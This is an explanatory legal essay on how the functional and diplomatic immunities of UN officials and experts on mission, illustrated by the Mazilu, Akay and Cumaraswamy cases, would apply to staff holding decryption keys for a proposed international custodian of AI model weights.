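# Functional immunity of international officials and host pressure on staff who hold decryption keys

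## Key-holders, host states and the immunity of international officials

International officials are the staff of organizations that states create by treaty, such as the United Nations. They work within reach of a state's police and courts, and are often citizens of that state. States have therefore agreed to give them functional immunity, which protects them from legal process for what they say and do in their official capacity. Legal process means any use of a state's judicial or administrative power against a person, including lawsuits, prosecutions, subpoenas and production orders. Functional immunity continues after the person leaves the post. Diplomatic immunity is wider because it protects a person from arrest and also covers private acts, but the protection for private acts ends when the person leaves the post.

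Governments and armed groups often ignore these rules. In March 2026, 118 United Nations staff were in detention around the world, up from 52 a year earlier (Global Issues, *UN chief calls for immediate release of 118 detained UN staff*, 2026).

The same law may one day matter to the staff of a custodian for AI models. A group of states that wanted to prevent any single government from controlling a powerful model might set up such a body to store the encrypted model weights and release them only under agreed conditions. No such custodian exists, so any claim about how the law would treat its staff applies known law, and known practice in managing cryptographic keys, to a proposed institution.

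Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained AI model, and anyone who has them and enough computing power can run the model. Encryption makes the file of weights unusable without a decryption key, which is a short string of digits, so a state that copied the encrypted file would also need the key. A custodian could split the key into n key shares and require some threshold number k of them, say three out of five, to use it. A key-holder is a person who controls a decryption key or a share of one.

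The host state is the state where the custodian's machines and staff are located. It might want to force the weights open, perhaps to run the model itself, or to stop a release that the other members have agreed to. Opening the weights requires the key-holder to hand over the key or use it, but the host can stop a release just by keeping the key-holder away. It could do this by arresting them the evening before, or possibly by not issuing a visa. Immunity for official acts protects key-holders better against pressure to open the weights than against being kept away from a release.

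### Why international officials have immunity

The starting point is the United Nations Charter. Article 100 forbids staff to seek or receive instructions from any government and binds every member state not to try to influence them. Article 105 gives the organization the privileges and immunities it needs to fulfil its purposes, and gives officials those they need for "the independent exercise of their functions". Article 105 supports Article 100, because staff can't reliably refuse instructions from a government that can jail or bankrupt them. For a key-holder on the United Nations staff, Article 100 would matter even before any question of immunity arose, because a host state that ordered the key-holder to decrypt something would be giving the kind of instruction the Charter rules out.

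The International Court of Justice's *Reparation for Injuries Suffered in the Service of the United Nations* (1949) gives the fullest early account of the reasoning. The General Assembly requested this advisory opinion in December 1948, after what it called a "series of tragic events" had befallen people working for the United Nations. It asked whether the organization could itself bring an international claim against a state responsible for their injuries. The Charter did not expressly provide for a claim on the victim's behalf. The Court reasoned that an organization must have the powers essential to its duties, even if its founding treaty does not state them, and that protecting its agents was one of those powers.

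The Court defined an agent broadly, as anyone whom an organ of the United Nations has charged with carrying out one of its functions, or helping to, whether or not the person is paid or permanently employed. It held that an agent must be able to count on the organization's protection and should not have to rely on that of his own state, because a person who depends on his state for safety is open to its influence. The United Nations can bring a claim even against the agent's own state, because the claim rests on his status as an agent. The judges agreed unanimously that the United Nations could claim for damage to itself, and voted eleven to four that it could claim for damage to the victim.

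The opinion is of limited use to a key-holder for two reasons. It concerns reparation, which comes after the harm, and compensation cannot make a key secret again once the host has extracted it. The Court also said that agents should need no protection but the organization's, except for the "more direct and immediate protection" due from the state where they happen to be. For a key-holder, that is the same state that is applying the pressure.

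### The General Convention, section by section

The Charter leaves the details to later agreements. The main one is the Convention on the Privileges and Immunities of the United Nations, or General Convention, which the General Assembly of the United Nations (1946) adopted on 13 February 1946. It has 162 parties, according to the *Obligations of Israel* opinion (United Nations, *Advisory opinion of the International Court of Justice on the obligations of Israel*, 2025). The Court stressed there that these immunities, which exist so that the organization can do its work, are functional and differ from the sovereign immunity that states enjoy as equals.

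Sections 2 to 4 protect the organization's property, premises and archives. Under Section 2, the organization, its property and its assets are immune from every form of legal process, "wherever located and by whomsoever held", unless it expressly waives the immunity in a particular case. No waiver can extend to execution, meaning the seizure of assets to satisfy a judgment. Section 3 makes the premises inviolable, so the authorities may not enter or search them. It also protects property and assets from search, requisition, confiscation, expropriation and any other interference, whether by the police, a ministry, a court or the legislature. Section 4 makes the archives inviolable, along with all documents the organization owns or holds.

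For a custodian within the United Nations, these are strong provisions. The words "by whomsoever held" would cover servers that the custodian owned but kept in a commercial data centre. The weights are a harder case. If a company deposited them but still owned them, they might not be the custodian's "property", and Section 3 would then protect the building and the disks more clearly than the data. Section 4 is more promising because it also covers documents that the organization holds but does not own. But a court would have to accept that a huge file of numbers is a document, a question the drafters had no reason to consider in 1946. Section 10 adds a right to use codes, but it does so in a passage about the organization's correspondence and would be hard to read as a general right to keep encrypted material from a host.

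None of this covers a passphrase that someone has memorized. If the custodian keeps its machines on inviolable premises and one employee knows the passphrase, a host state that respects the premises will focus on the employee instead.

She would come under Article V of the General Convention, which covers officials. Section 17 lets the Secretary-General specify who counts as an official, and since December 1946 the category has included all staff except those recruited locally and paid by the hour. A locally hired technician on an hourly rate could therefore have access to the custodian's machines but no immunity under Article V. The same section requires the organization to give governments the names of its officials from time to time, so the host would know who works there, though not necessarily who holds a key.

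Section 18(a) gives officials functional immunity, which protects them from legal process for words spoken or written and for "all acts performed by them in their official capacity". In its 2025 opinion, the Court explained that officials have this immunity because such acts count as acts of the organization. Guarding a key, using it on instructions and refusing to give it to the police would all seem to qualify if they were part of the job. The other paragraphs exempt officials from tax on their salaries, national service, immigration restrictions and alien registration, and cover currency exchange, repatriation in a crisis and the import of furniture. A United Nations legal opinion treats fingerprinting and iris scans as alien registration, which officials need not undergo.

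Section 19 reserves the privileges and immunities of diplomatic envoys for the Secretary-General and all Assistant Secretaries-General, with their spouses and minor children. Eligibility depends on rank rather than the sensitivity of the work, so an engineer who held the only key to the most sensitive file would have the same immunity as a translator.

A separate article covers experts on mission, who are not staff but perform a task for the United Nations. One example is a special rapporteur, who investigates and reports on a human rights subject. Section 22 gives these experts immunity from personal arrest or detention, from seizure of their baggage, and from legal process for words and acts in the course of the mission. All their papers and documents are inviolable, and they have the right to use codes in communicating with the organization. Section 22 also provides that immunity from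 legal process continues after the mission ends. Section 18 has no such provision for officials, but it is usually read to the same effect, because the immunity attaches to the act, which stays official whatever the person does next.

| Person | Legal process over official acts | Arrest or detention | Legal process over private acts | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secretary-General and Assistant Secretaries-General (Sections 18 and 19) | Immune | Immune, like a diplomatic envoy | Immune while in post, with the exceptions that apply to envoys | Inviolable, like an envoy's |
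| Other officials (Section 18) | Immune | No express protection | Not immune | Only the organization's own archives and documents (Section 4) |
| Experts on mission (Section 22) | Immune, including after the mission | Immune during the mission | No express immunity beyond the bar on arrest | All papers and documents inviolable |
| Local staff on hourly pay | No immunity under Article V | No immunity under Article V | Not immune | Only the organization's own archives and documents (Section 4) |

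Sections 20 and 23 grant these people immunity in the interests of the United Nations, not for their personal benefit, and give the Secretary-General the power to waive it. (The Security Council decides whether to waive the Secretary-General's own immunity.) He has both the right and the duty to waive immunity when, in his opinion, it would impede the course of justice and he can waive it without prejudice to the organization's interests. He also determines whether an act was official, and there is a strong presumption that his finding is correct. United Nations staff policy therefore requires employees to report any such issue to him immediately and forbids them to settle it themselves. If a key-holder gave in after two days of questioning, handed over the key and signed a waiver of her immunity, the waiver would have no legal effect, but the host would still have the key.

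In return for these immunities, Section 21 requires the organization to cooperate with national authorities to help the administration of justice, secure respect for police regulations and prevent abuse of the immunities. A key-holder who sold a copy of the weights could not expect the custodian to shelter her, and a custodian that tried would breach its own obligations.

The last two provisions concern disputes. Because outsiders cannot sue the organization in the ordinary way, Section 29 requires it to provide another means of settling private-law claims against it and disputes involving officials whose immunity has not been waived. A company that lost its weights through a custodian's carelessness would be entitled to such a forum. Section 30 sends disagreements about the General Convention to the International Court of Justice. If the United Nations and a member state disagree, the Court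 is asked for an advisory opinion, which both sides must accept as decisive even though advisory opinions are not normally binding. The process is slow, however, and an adverse opinion two years later may not deter a host that only wants to delay a release.

### Arrest and the silence of Section 18

Section 22 expressly bars the arrest of experts, but Section 18 contains no such wording for ordinary officials. The omission is unlikely to be careless drafting, because Section 11, on the representatives of member states, also grants immunity from personal arrest or detention, in the same phrase. The drafters therefore used the phrase both before and after the article on officials.

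A host may not arrest an official as freely as it may arrest anyone else. Because an arrest is a use of state power against a person, arresting an official for something she did in the course of her duties is legal process over an official act, which Section 18(a) forbids. JURIST's *UN chief says continued detention of 118 UN staffers across globe violates* (2026) describes the Court's advisory opinions as extending immunity to cover arrest, detention and forced testimony, for both officials and experts, in the home country as well as the host.

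Arrest on other grounds remains an open problem. Functional immunity offers no defence to a charge of drunk driving or tax fraud, and it should not. But the host chooses the charge, so a government that wants to stop a release on Thursday can arrest a key-holder on Wednesday over an alleged customs offence. The Secretary-General may answer that the charge is a pretext and that the key-holder's official work is the real target. He may well be right, but the release date will have passed by then. An expert on mission in the same position could invoke a flat prohibition on arrest that does not depend on the charge.

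The prohibition does not guarantee that a host state will comply. Tunisia arrested Moncef Kartas, a citizen of both Tunisia and Germany, in March 2019, when he was an arms expert on the panel that monitored the Security Council's sanctions on Libya. The United Nations (2020) published a submission on his behalf that sets out the complaint about his detention. The express words of Section 22 give an expert a shorter argument, with fewer facts for the host to dispute.

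### Reservations and the host's own citizens

Section 15 prevents representatives of states from invoking the main protections against their own government. Section 18 makes no distinction by nationality, so officials can invoke their protections against their own government, which matters for staff who work in their home country. Global Issues' *Local staff ‘particularly vulnerable’ to detention, as UN calls for their release* (2025) reports that Secretary-General António Guterres has called locally recruited staff "particularly vulnerable" to detention.

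States could, however, attach reservations when they joined, to exclude certain provisions. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Convention on the Privileges and Immunities of the United Nations* lists 24 parties with reservations or declarations. Many concern the state's own nationals, and most of those are about money or military service. Canada taxes the United Nations salaries of Canadian citizens who live in Canada. Armenia, South Korea, Laos, Nepal, Thailand and the United States do not exempt their nationals from national service. A host with such a reservation could call up a key-holder who is its national in the week of a release. This would not be a prosecution, and it need not relate to her official acts.

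Venezuela went much further by extending the rule of Section 15 to officials and experts. By its terms, this extension leaves a Venezuelan official with no immunity against Venezuela under those articles. Mexico took a middle course, limiting its nationals to some of the listed privileges when they work on Mexican territory but keeping immunity for official acts and the bar on arresting experts.

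The United States raised the tax and service points in 1946, when the drafting committee otherwise approved the text unanimously, according to a United Nations report of that year. It joined the convention only in 1970, although the UN headquarters had been in New York for most of that time. Its reservation also preserves the power to expel foreigners who abuse their residence through activities outside their official capacity. The Secretary of State must approve each expulsion in advance, after consulting the Secretary-General if the person is an official or an expert. Lawfully expelling a custodian would remove a key-holder just as an arrest would.

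Another group of reservations weakens the procedure for settling disputes. According to the texts in the Dutch Treaty Database, thirteen parties, including China and Russia, reject or limit Section 30. Most insist that a dispute can go to the Court only with the consent of every party to the dispute. The United Kingdom objected to nine of the thirteen, arguing that states have no right to make such a reservation. If a custodian had its seat in one of these countries, the General Assembly could still ask the Court for an opinion under the Charter, but the host would not have promised in advance to treat the answer as decisive.

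### Organizations outside the United Nations

All this applies to the United Nations itself, so a custodian would be covered if it were part of the organization. Otherwise it would need its own arrangements, as other bodies do. Specialized agencies such as the World Health Organization have a separate treaty, the United Nations' 1947 *Convention on the Privileges and Immunities of the Specialized Agencies*. Each of its 131 parties chooses which agencies to apply it to. The International Atomic Energy Agency has its own agreement, and a study by the United Nations secretariat (1967) noted that its provisions mostly follow the 1947 treaty closely.

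The two conventions have often served as a model when a government invites a new intergovernmental body to set up its seat, according to the Union of International Associations' *Convention on Privileges and Immunities of Specialized Agencies* (1988). The body then negotiates a headquarters agreement with its host, and until it has one, the position of its staff can be uncertain. UNCITRAL, the United Nations commission on trade law, was still working through the immunities of a planned Advisory Centre and its staff after its July 2025 session.

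A custodian negotiating a headquarters agreement could ask for what Section 18 lacks, such as an express bar on arresting key-holders, and could refuse to move in without it. Even within the United Nations, Section 36 allows supplementary agreements with individual members, subject to the General Assembly's approval. The drawback is that a host may be able to end a headquarters agreement, depending on its termination clause. A host cannot simply cancel the General Convention in a crisis, because Section 35 keeps it in force for each party for as long as that state remains a member of the United Nations, unless a revised convention replaces it.

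A treaty binds only its parties, so states that have not signed it pose a further difficulty. The article *UN and the ICC* suggests that non-members must также respect the United Nations' immunities, because the International Court of Justice ruled in 1949 that the organization's legal personality holds against them. But that ruling relied on the UN having been founded by fifty states, the vast majority of the international community at the time. Five or six governments with advanced AI industries could not easily make the same argument for a custodian they set up themselves.

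### The forms of pressure

A host state could pressure key-holders in several ways, all of which governments or private parties have already used. The bluntest is detention or a ban on leaving the country, which Romania, Türkiye and the Houthi authorities in Yemen have imposed on people working for the United Nations. A lawsuit is slower, but the government does not have to start it. In Malaysia, private companies sued a special rapporteur for sums that would have ruined him. A subpoena, like those World Bank investigators faced in Canada, demands testimony or documents, which for a key-holder could include the key.

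A state can also refuse an official a visa, which leaves the official free but unable to enter the country where they are needed. Section 18(d) exempts officials from immigration restrictions, but Section 25 only requires states to deal with their visa applications "as speedily as possible", and Israel's treatment of United Nations staff shows that this leaves much room for dispute. Sanctions require no arrest, and a state other than the host can impose them. The United States has sanctioned judges and prosecutors of the International Criminal Court and a United Nations rapporteur.

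A state can also directly order someone to surrender a key. The best-known example involves Lavabit, an American email company whose owner had no immunity to invoke.

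## The Mazilu and Akay cases, in which home states held their own nationals

Romania nominated its citizen Dumitru Mazilu to a United Nations human rights body and later refused to let him leave the country to do the work. The dispute led to the International Court of Justice's *Applicability of Article VI, Section 22* (1989), an advisory opinion on whether an expert on mission has immunity against his home state. In 2016 Türkiye arrested Aydin Sefa Akay, a Turkish judge on a United Nations tribunal. Akay fared worse than Mazilu, even though he had diplomatic immunity, which is wider than Mazilu's protection, and the tribunal issued a binding order for his release.

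### Mazilu's report on human rights and youth

In March 1984 the Commission on Human Rights elected Mazilu to its Sub-Commission on Prevention of Discrimination and Protection of Minorities, whose members serve as individual experts rather than government representatives. In August 1985 the Sub-Commission asked him for a report on human rights and youth, especially young people's rights to life, education and work. He was due to present it in 1986, but the Sub-Commission did not meet that year. When its next session opened in Geneva on 10 August 1987, Mazilu was absent and his report had not arrived. Romania's mission wrote that he had suffered a heart attack and was still in hospital, and a telegram signed "D. Mazilu" also gave heart disease as the reason.

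Mazilu gave a different account in his letters. In December 1987 he wrote that he had received none of the messages the UN's Centre for Human Rights had been sending him. In January 1988 he said that he had been in hospital twice and had been forced to retire from his government posts. He also said that he was willing to come to Geneva but that the authorities had refused him a travel permit. In April he added that he had refused a request from a special foreign ministry commission to give up the report voluntarily. He complained repeatedly of strong pressure on himself and his family.

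Romania maintained that Mazilu had applied for disability retirement himself and that a panel of doctors had approved it. Both sides agreed that he had been seriously ill in 1987. But his illness does not explain why Romania refused him a travel permit, because it had little reason to refuse one if it thought he was too sick to travel.

The United Nations asked its information centre in Bucharest to pass on a ticket to Geneva to Mazilu, and it asked Romania's mission to forward his research material. In June 1988 it offered to send a staff member to Bucharest to work with him, provided that Romania let him present the result in person. Romania wrote that month that Ion Diaconu, the new Romanian member, had offered to write the report instead. Mazilu's term as a member had ended in December 1987. The Under-Secretary-General for Human Rights replied that only the Sub-Commission or a higher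 body could reassign the report.

Mazilu missed the August 1988 session too. The telegrams inviting him never arrived, and the information centre could not find him. A Romanian diplomat in New York called the case an internal matter between a citizen and his government, and said that Romania would allow no visit. On 1 September the Sub-Commission voted 16 to 4, with 3 abstentions, to invoke the General Convention and to seek an opinion from the Court if Romania denied that the Convention applied. Romania denied it in January 1989. On 24 May the Economic and Social Council, the Commission's parent body, voted 24 to 8, with 19 abstentions, to ask the Court for an opinion.

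Mazilu's report reached Geneva before the Court answered. He sent it in instalments through various channels, and the Sub-Commission circulated it in July 1989. Romania dismissed it as a "so-called report" and wrote that his illness had left him without the intellectual capacity for such work. The Sub-Commission responded by asking him to update the report and present it in person at the next session.

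### A request outside Section 30

Under Section 30 of the General Convention, both sides would have had to accept the Court's opinion as decisive. But Romania had joined the convention in 1956 with a reservation to that section. The reservation required the consent of every party before any dispute went to the Court, and it rejected the decisive effect of advisory opinions. The Council therefore based its request on Article 96 of the Charter instead of Section 30. Article 96 allows authorized UN organs to ask the Court for advice on legal questions that arise in their work.

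Romania objected that this was a way around its reservation. It argued that if the United Nations could take the convention's rules to the Court without the disputes clause, states would end up with obligations they had never accepted. The Court answered that advice under Article 96 goes to the organ that requests it and binds no one, so the Court does not need any state's consent to give it. The Court should still decline if a reply would amount to settling a dispute that a state had not agreed to submit. It found no such problem here, because whether Section 22 applied to Mazilu was separate from the wider dispute over how Romania had treated him.

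This route required the United Nations to ask a narrow question. The Secretary-General pointed out that the request did not cover which privileges Mazilu had or whether Romania had violated them. The organization could obtain at most an authoritative reading of the treaty, without a finding against Romania, and Romania would have no duty to accept it.

The Court also left open whether a reservation like Romania's would block a request that did rely on Section 30 or only remove the opinion's decisive effect.

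### Whom Section 22 protects, when and where

Romania argued that rapporteurs work only occasionally and so are not experts on mission. It added that even if they were, their protection would begin only when they set out on a journey for the mission, and that in their own country they would be protected only for what they said or wrote as part of the mission. On 15 December 1989 the Court unanimously held that Section 22 applied to Mazilu.

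The General Convention does not define experts on mission, and the drafting records do not show why the drafters added an article about them. The Court therefore reasoned from the article's purpose, which is to let the United Nations give tasks to people outside its staff and to guarantee their independence. An expert's status depends on the nature of the mission, not on salary, contract or the length of the task. The United Nations had already treated a wide range of people as experts on mission, including members of the International Law Commission. A rapporteur who does independent research for the Sub-Commission also qualifies, even after his term as a member has ended. By the same reasoning, an outside cryptographer who held a key share part-time for a custodian within the United Nations might qualify, and would then have the express protection from arrest that ordinary staff lack.

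The Court concluded that Section 22 protects an expert for the whole period of the mission, whether or not the expert travels. It looked at the word "mission", which once implied that someone was sent somewhere but has long meant any task entrusted to a person. Although some of the privileges in Section 22, such as those for baggage, are useful mainly to travellers, others, such as the inviolability of papers, are just as useful to an expert working in his own city.

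The Court relied on the fact that Section 15 makes an exception for a representative's own government, while the articles on officials and experts do not. It explained that the purpose of those articles requires every state, including the state of nationality and the state of residence, to respect the independence of officials and experts. Some states had made reservations about their own nationals, which the Court took as confirmation, since these would have been unnecessary if the convention did not protect people at home. An expert can therefore invoke Section 22 against his home state unless that state has made a valid reservation to it. Romania's reservation concerned only Section 30.

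The Court declined to assess Mazilu's health. The decision whether to keep him as rapporteur belonged to the United Nations, and the Sub-Commission had chosen to keep him several times. A home state therefore cannot end an expert's status by declaring him unfit. This would matter to any key-holder whose government said she was too ill to work.

Whether Romania had to let Mazilu travel is less clear. Section 22 does not list a right to leave one's own country, but the Court said that rapporteurs have the privileges they need to make contacts useful for preparing, drafting and presenting their reports. That wording supports an argument that Romania should have let the United Nations reach him, and perhaps that it should have let him go to Geneva, but the Court drew neither conclusion.

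The Romanian government fell in the revolution of 22 December 1989, a week after the opinion, so it never had to decide whether to comply. Mazilu briefly became one of the leaders of the body that replaced it.

### The arrest of Judge Akay

Akay was a former Turkish ambassador who had already served as a judge on the tribunal for Rwanda. In 2016 he was a judge on the International Residual Mechanism for Criminal Tribunals (the Mechanism), which the Security Council created to finish the work of the tribunals for Rwanda and the former Yugoslavia. Its judges work from home as far as possible to save money. On 25 July 2016 the Mechanism's president, Theodor Meron, assigned Akay to a five-judge bench to consider a request from Augustin Ngirabatware, a Rwandan politician serving 30 years for genocide and other crimes, for a review of the judgment against him.

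Ten days earlier, part of the Turkish army had attempted a coup. The government blamed the movement of Fethullah Gülen, a cleric living in the United States, and arrested a great many suspected members. The European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Aydin Sefa Akay v. Türkiye* (2024) records that on 21 September police arrested Akay at his home on an island near Istanbul, searched the house and took four computers, three mobile phones and two books. A week later a court in Ankara ordered him held until trial.

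The main evidence against Akay was that he had used ByLock, an encrypted messaging app that prosecutors said only members of the Gülen movement used. Akay readily admitted using it and said he had downloaded it from Google's public app store to discuss Freemasonry with a former foreign minister of Burkina Faso, where Akay had been ambassador. His lawyer argued that anyone could install the app and that some of the messages in the file might be forgeries. The other evidence was two books, one by Gülen, from a library of more than 2,000. Türkiye's Constitutional Court later accepted that investigators could treat his use of the app as strong evidence of membership.

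That reasoning should worry a custodian, because its key-holders would need encrypted communication software for their work, and a hostile prosecutor might present it as evidence of an unrelated crime.

Akay's immunity came from Article 29 of the Mechanism's statute, which gives the president, the prosecutor and the registrar the privileges of diplomatic envoys, and gives the other judges the same privileges "when engaged on the business of the Mechanism". His lawyer raised the immunity on 24 October 2016, and the next day the United Nations formally asserted it and asked for his immediate release.

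Türkiye replied that Akay had only functional immunity, which did not cover membership of a terrorist organization. But Akay could rely on diplomatic immunity, which does not depend on the charge. With functional immunity alone, Türkiye's argument would have been hard to answer, since nobody claimed that the alleged conduct was part of his work as a judge.

### The order for his release

Meron asked the Turkish government for its views and held a public hearing in The Hague on 17 January 2017, but Türkiye neither replied nor attended. On 31 January he ordered Türkiye to end all proceedings against Akay and release him by 14 February. The order was binding under Security Council Resolution 1966, which requires every state to comply with the Mechanism's orders. Meron noted that Türkiye, then a member of the Security Council, had voted for the Mechanism's statute.

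Two days after the order, the Ankara prosecutor filed an indictment. The trial court refused to release Akay the day after the deadline and, in its ruling, confused the Mechanism with the International Criminal Court. On 6 March, Meron found that Türkiye had breached its obligations and reported it to the Security Council. JURIST's *UN court refers Turkey to Security Council over detained judge* (2017) records his ruling that Türkiye's conduct was obstructing the case and threatening the independence of the Mechanism's judges. Akay stayed in detention for another three months.

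The Mechanism could have replaced Akay and continued the case. In a passage of the January order reproduced in the IRMCT's *Replacement of a Judge*, Meron refused to do so at that stage, because treating a detained judge as easily replaceable would show that the Mechanism did not value judicial independence. Ngirabatware, who had not caused the delay, had to wait.

On 14 June 2017 the Ankara court convicted Akay of membership of an armed terrorist organization and sentenced him to seven years and six months in prison. It released him pending appeal, four months after the deadline, but banned him from leaving Türkiye. He then resumed work on the Ngirabatware case from home.

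On 29 June 2018 the Secretary-General, António Guterres, reappointed every judge who wanted to continue except Akay, according to the IRMCT's *Statement of the President on the non-reappointment of Judge Akay* (2018). Türkiye had called for his removal, as Detektor's *Hague Judge Loses Job After Turkish Terrorism Conviction* (2018) reports, and Meron called the decision not to reappoint him a "dangerous precedent". That December, Meron told the Security Council he regretted that the United Nations had not found a better resolution, as quoted in UN News' *UN should be ‘exemplary’ in defending judicial independence* (2018).

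The same month, the General Assembly elected another Turkish judge, Yusuf Aksar, after vacancies that included Akay's (IRMCT, *General Assembly elects Judge Yusuf Aksar of Turkey*, 2018). In Mazilu's case, by contrast, the United Nations had rejected Romania's substitute and kept Mazilu.

### The European Court's judgment

Akay applied to the European Court of Human Rights in December 2016, while still in detention. On 23 April 2024, the court unanimously found that Türkiye had violated his rights to liberty and to respect for his private life and home.

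The European Court has no power to rule on United Nations immunities as such, so it considered Akay's immunity under Article 5 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which allows detention only under a procedure prescribed by law. That law includes relevant international law and must be clear enough for people to foresee how it will apply to them. The judges therefore asked whether anyone could have foreseen how the Turkish courts would interpret his immunity.

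The European Court first criticized the delay. The Turkish courts did not examine Akay's immunity in any detail until they convicted him, more than seven months after his lawyer had raised it. By then any protection it offered was useless. The European Court held that this delay alone violated Article 5, however the immunity question should have been decided.

The Turkish authorities had also changed their reasons. The foreign ministry and the trial court said Akay had only functional immunity. The appeal court applied Section 15, treating the judge as if he represented his government. The Constitutional Court did the same, and added that a diplomat has no immunity from the courts of the state that sends him abroad.

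The European Court rejected all of this. The statute's wording matches Section 19 of the General Convention, which gives the most senior UN officials diplomatic immunity. Akay therefore appeared to have full diplomatic immunity, including protection from any arrest, from his assignment to the case until his term ended on 30 June 2018. This immunity covered him while he worked from home. He had a diplomat's privileges without being a diplomat, so there was no sending state. He also could not represent his government, because a judge must be independent of every government. Section 15 was an especially weak basis for the Turkish rulings, because the International Court of Justice had used it in 1989 to explain why officials and experts are protected in their own countries.

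Türkiye had warned that such immunity would let UN judges commit murder or terrorism in their own countries without punishment. The possibility of waiver answers most of this objection. In ASIL's *The Immunity of International Judges in Their Home Countries*, Ady Niv, a former lawyer at the Mechanism, gives the example of Lydia Mugambe, another Mechanism judge. A UK court convicted her of modern slavery after her immunity was waived. Türkiye never obtained a waiver for Akay.

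The ruling on the search matters to anyone who works for an international organization from home. Akay did his judicial work at home, so the European Court compared his house to an office and gave it heightened protection, like that of a lawyer's premises. Türkiye argued that he had not mentioned his immunity during the search. The judges replied that the immunity belonged to the United Nations, so he could not have waived it by keeping silent.

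The judgment favors a key-holder working from home, but such a ruling comes too late to protect a key. The police took Akay's computers and phones on the day they arrested him, more than seven years before the court ruled the search unlawful. If one of those machines had held a key share, the authorities could have copied it at any time in between.

Niv doubts that the judgment extends to international judges in general. Dutch judges of the International Court of Justice have only functional immunity in the Netherlands, where the court sits. Judges of the International Criminal Court are inviolable in their home states only as far as their independent work requires. He considers Akay's position unusual because the Mechanism expected him to work in Türkiye. He also thinks that a charge as serious as taking part in a coup might justify setting immunity aside, if the national courts considered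 the question at the outset.

If a custodian wants its key-holders to have diplomatic immunity in their home states, its founding treaty should therefore expressly grant this immunity and provide that they may work in those states.

The European Court awarded Akay €21,100 in damages and €7,000 in costs but did not order his release. It reasoned that his unlawful detention had ended in June 2017 and that he was now serving a sentence after conviction, which was a different legal basis for holding him. Türkiye's highest appeal court had upheld the conviction in 2021. The European Court left it to Türkiye to choose how to repair the violations.

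Two of the judges added that immunity must not become an "empty shell" and that reparation should put Akay in the position he would have been in without the violations. EJIL: Talk!'s *On an International Judge’s Immunity* attributes the result to his non-reappointment, which ended his diplomatic immunity, and argues that Türkiye benefited from its own wrongdoing. The European Court did not give that reason for refusing to order his release. The criticism still has merit, because when Akay went to prison in 2021, he no longer held a post whose immunity could have prevented his imprisonment.

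### What each man obtained

| | Mazilu | Akay |
|---|---|---|
| Protection | Section 22, as an expert on mission | Diplomatic immunity while working on a case |
| What the home state did | Refused a travel permit and blocked contact | Arrested, searched, tried and imprisoned him |
| First ruling from an international court | Non-binding opinion, 23 months after he reported the refusal | Binding order, just over four months after his arrest |
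| Later ruling | None | European Court judgment, seven years and seven months after his arrest |
| Effect on his freedom | None before the government fell | None from the order; release pending appeal after almost nine months, then prison |
| Effect on his work | Report circulated before the opinion | Back at work after almost nine months; lost his post a year later |

Akay had stronger immunity than Mazilu and got a stronger ruling sooner. This didn't help him much, because neither the Mechanism nor the Security Council made Türkiye comply. The binding order put Türkiye clearly in the wrong, and the European Court cited it in his favour, but a government that had decided to keep him in custody could tolerate that.

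How much each government could obstruct the work also depended on whether the official had to be present. Mazilu could smuggle out a written report in pieces, and his government could not undo its circulation. Akay had to take part in the case himself, so the work stopped while he was detained. A key-holder who must be present for a release would be in Akay's position.

The United Nations also supported the two men differently. The Sub-Commission kept Mazilu as its rapporteur after his term as a member had expired, which preserved his status as an expert and made the Court's opinion possible. The Secretary-General let Akay's appointment lapse while his appeals were pending. Officials whose immunity depends on holding a post can lose it when their appointment ends, so a custodian that wanted to protect its key-holders would need a rule that their appointments continue while a government is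 detaining or prosecuting them.

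## The Cumaraswamy case and who decides whether an act was official

Romania and Türkiye used their own officials against Mazilu and Akay. In Malaysia, private plaintiffs sued a United Nations expert over a magazine interview, and the government was involved mainly through what it failed to tell its courts. Functional immunity depends on the Secretary-General's finding that an act was official, and the dispute led to an International Court of Justice advisory opinion on how national courts should treat that finding, *Difference Relating to Immunity from Legal Process of a Special Rapporteur* (1999).

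### The interview and the four lawsuits

Param Cumaraswamy, a Malaysian jurist, became the Commission on Human Rights' special rapporteur on the independence of judges and lawyers in April 1994. The unpaid post required him to look into serious allegations anywhere in the world. In August 1995 he announced that he would investigate complaints about Malaysia's courts.

That November, *International Commercial Litigation*, a British magazine that also circulated in Malaysia, published David Samuels's article "Malaysian Justice on Trial". Samuels quoted several Malaysian lawyers, including Cumaraswamy, whom he identified more than once as the special rapporteur. Cumaraswamy said that one recent case looked like "a very obvious, perhaps even glaring example of judge-choosing", though he had not finished investigating it. He also said there were many complaints that powerful business people could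 manipulate the courts. He named nobody and said he had not made up his mind.

In December 1995, MBf Capital and MBf Northern Securities wrote to Cumaraswamy that he had in effect accused them of corruption. A year later they sued him for a combined 60 million ringgit, then about $24 million. The lawyer V.K. Lingam claimed another 60 million, the businessman Vincent Tan and two of his companies claimed 100 million, and the companies Insas and Megapolitan Nominees claimed 60 million. Malaysiakini's *Judicial process 'perceived as being used to stifle free speech'* puts the total at 280 million ringgit, or about $112 million at the exchange rates of the time.

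The United Nations dated the last three suits to July, October and November 1997. In its written statement to the Court, the Government of Malaysia (1998) dated all four to December 1996. The plaintiffs probably filed all four together but served three of them months later.

### The Secretary-General's note and the minister's certificate

On 28 December 1995, before anyone had sued, the United Nations first asked Malaysia to tell its courts about Cumaraswamy's immunity. On 7 March 1997 the Secretary-General, Kofi Annan, issued a formal note confirming that Cumaraswamy had spoken the words in the course of his mission and was therefore immune from legal process over them. Cumaraswamy filed the note with the High Court in Kuala Lumpur, where he had applied to have the first suit set aside.

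Malaysian law lets the foreign minister certify to the courts facts about a person's immunity. United Nations lawyers saw a draft of the minister's certificate for Cumaraswamy on 5 March and told Malaysian diplomats that it was inadequate. The minister filed it unchanged a week later. It stated that Cumaraswamy was immune "only in respect of" what he said or did in the course of his mission, and it left out the Secretary-General's finding that the interview was part of the mission. The judge therefore received that finding only from the defendant, without the government's support.

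On 28 June 1997, in *MBf Capital Bhd and Another v. Dato’ Param Cumaraswamy* (1997), the judge ruled that she could not hold Cumaraswamy "absolutely protected" by immunity. She considered the Secretary-General's note merely "an opinion", with little value as evidence and no binding force, and called the minister's certificate a "bland statement" with room for interpretation. She left the trial to decide whether the interview fell within his mission, and ordered him to pay costs and file his defence within 14 days.

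The Court of Appeal upheld her decision in October. In its view, the General Convention lets the Secretary-General waive an immunity but not declare that particular words were official. In February 1998 the Federal Court, Malaysia's highest, refused leave for a further appeal. Its judges described Cumaraswamy as "an unpaid, part-time provider of information" rather than a sovereign or full diplomat.

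By August 1998, Cumaraswamy faced bills of 860,000 ringgit, about $215,000, for the other side's legal costs. He owed this because he had lost two appeals on a preliminary point, before any court had considered whether he had defamed anyone.

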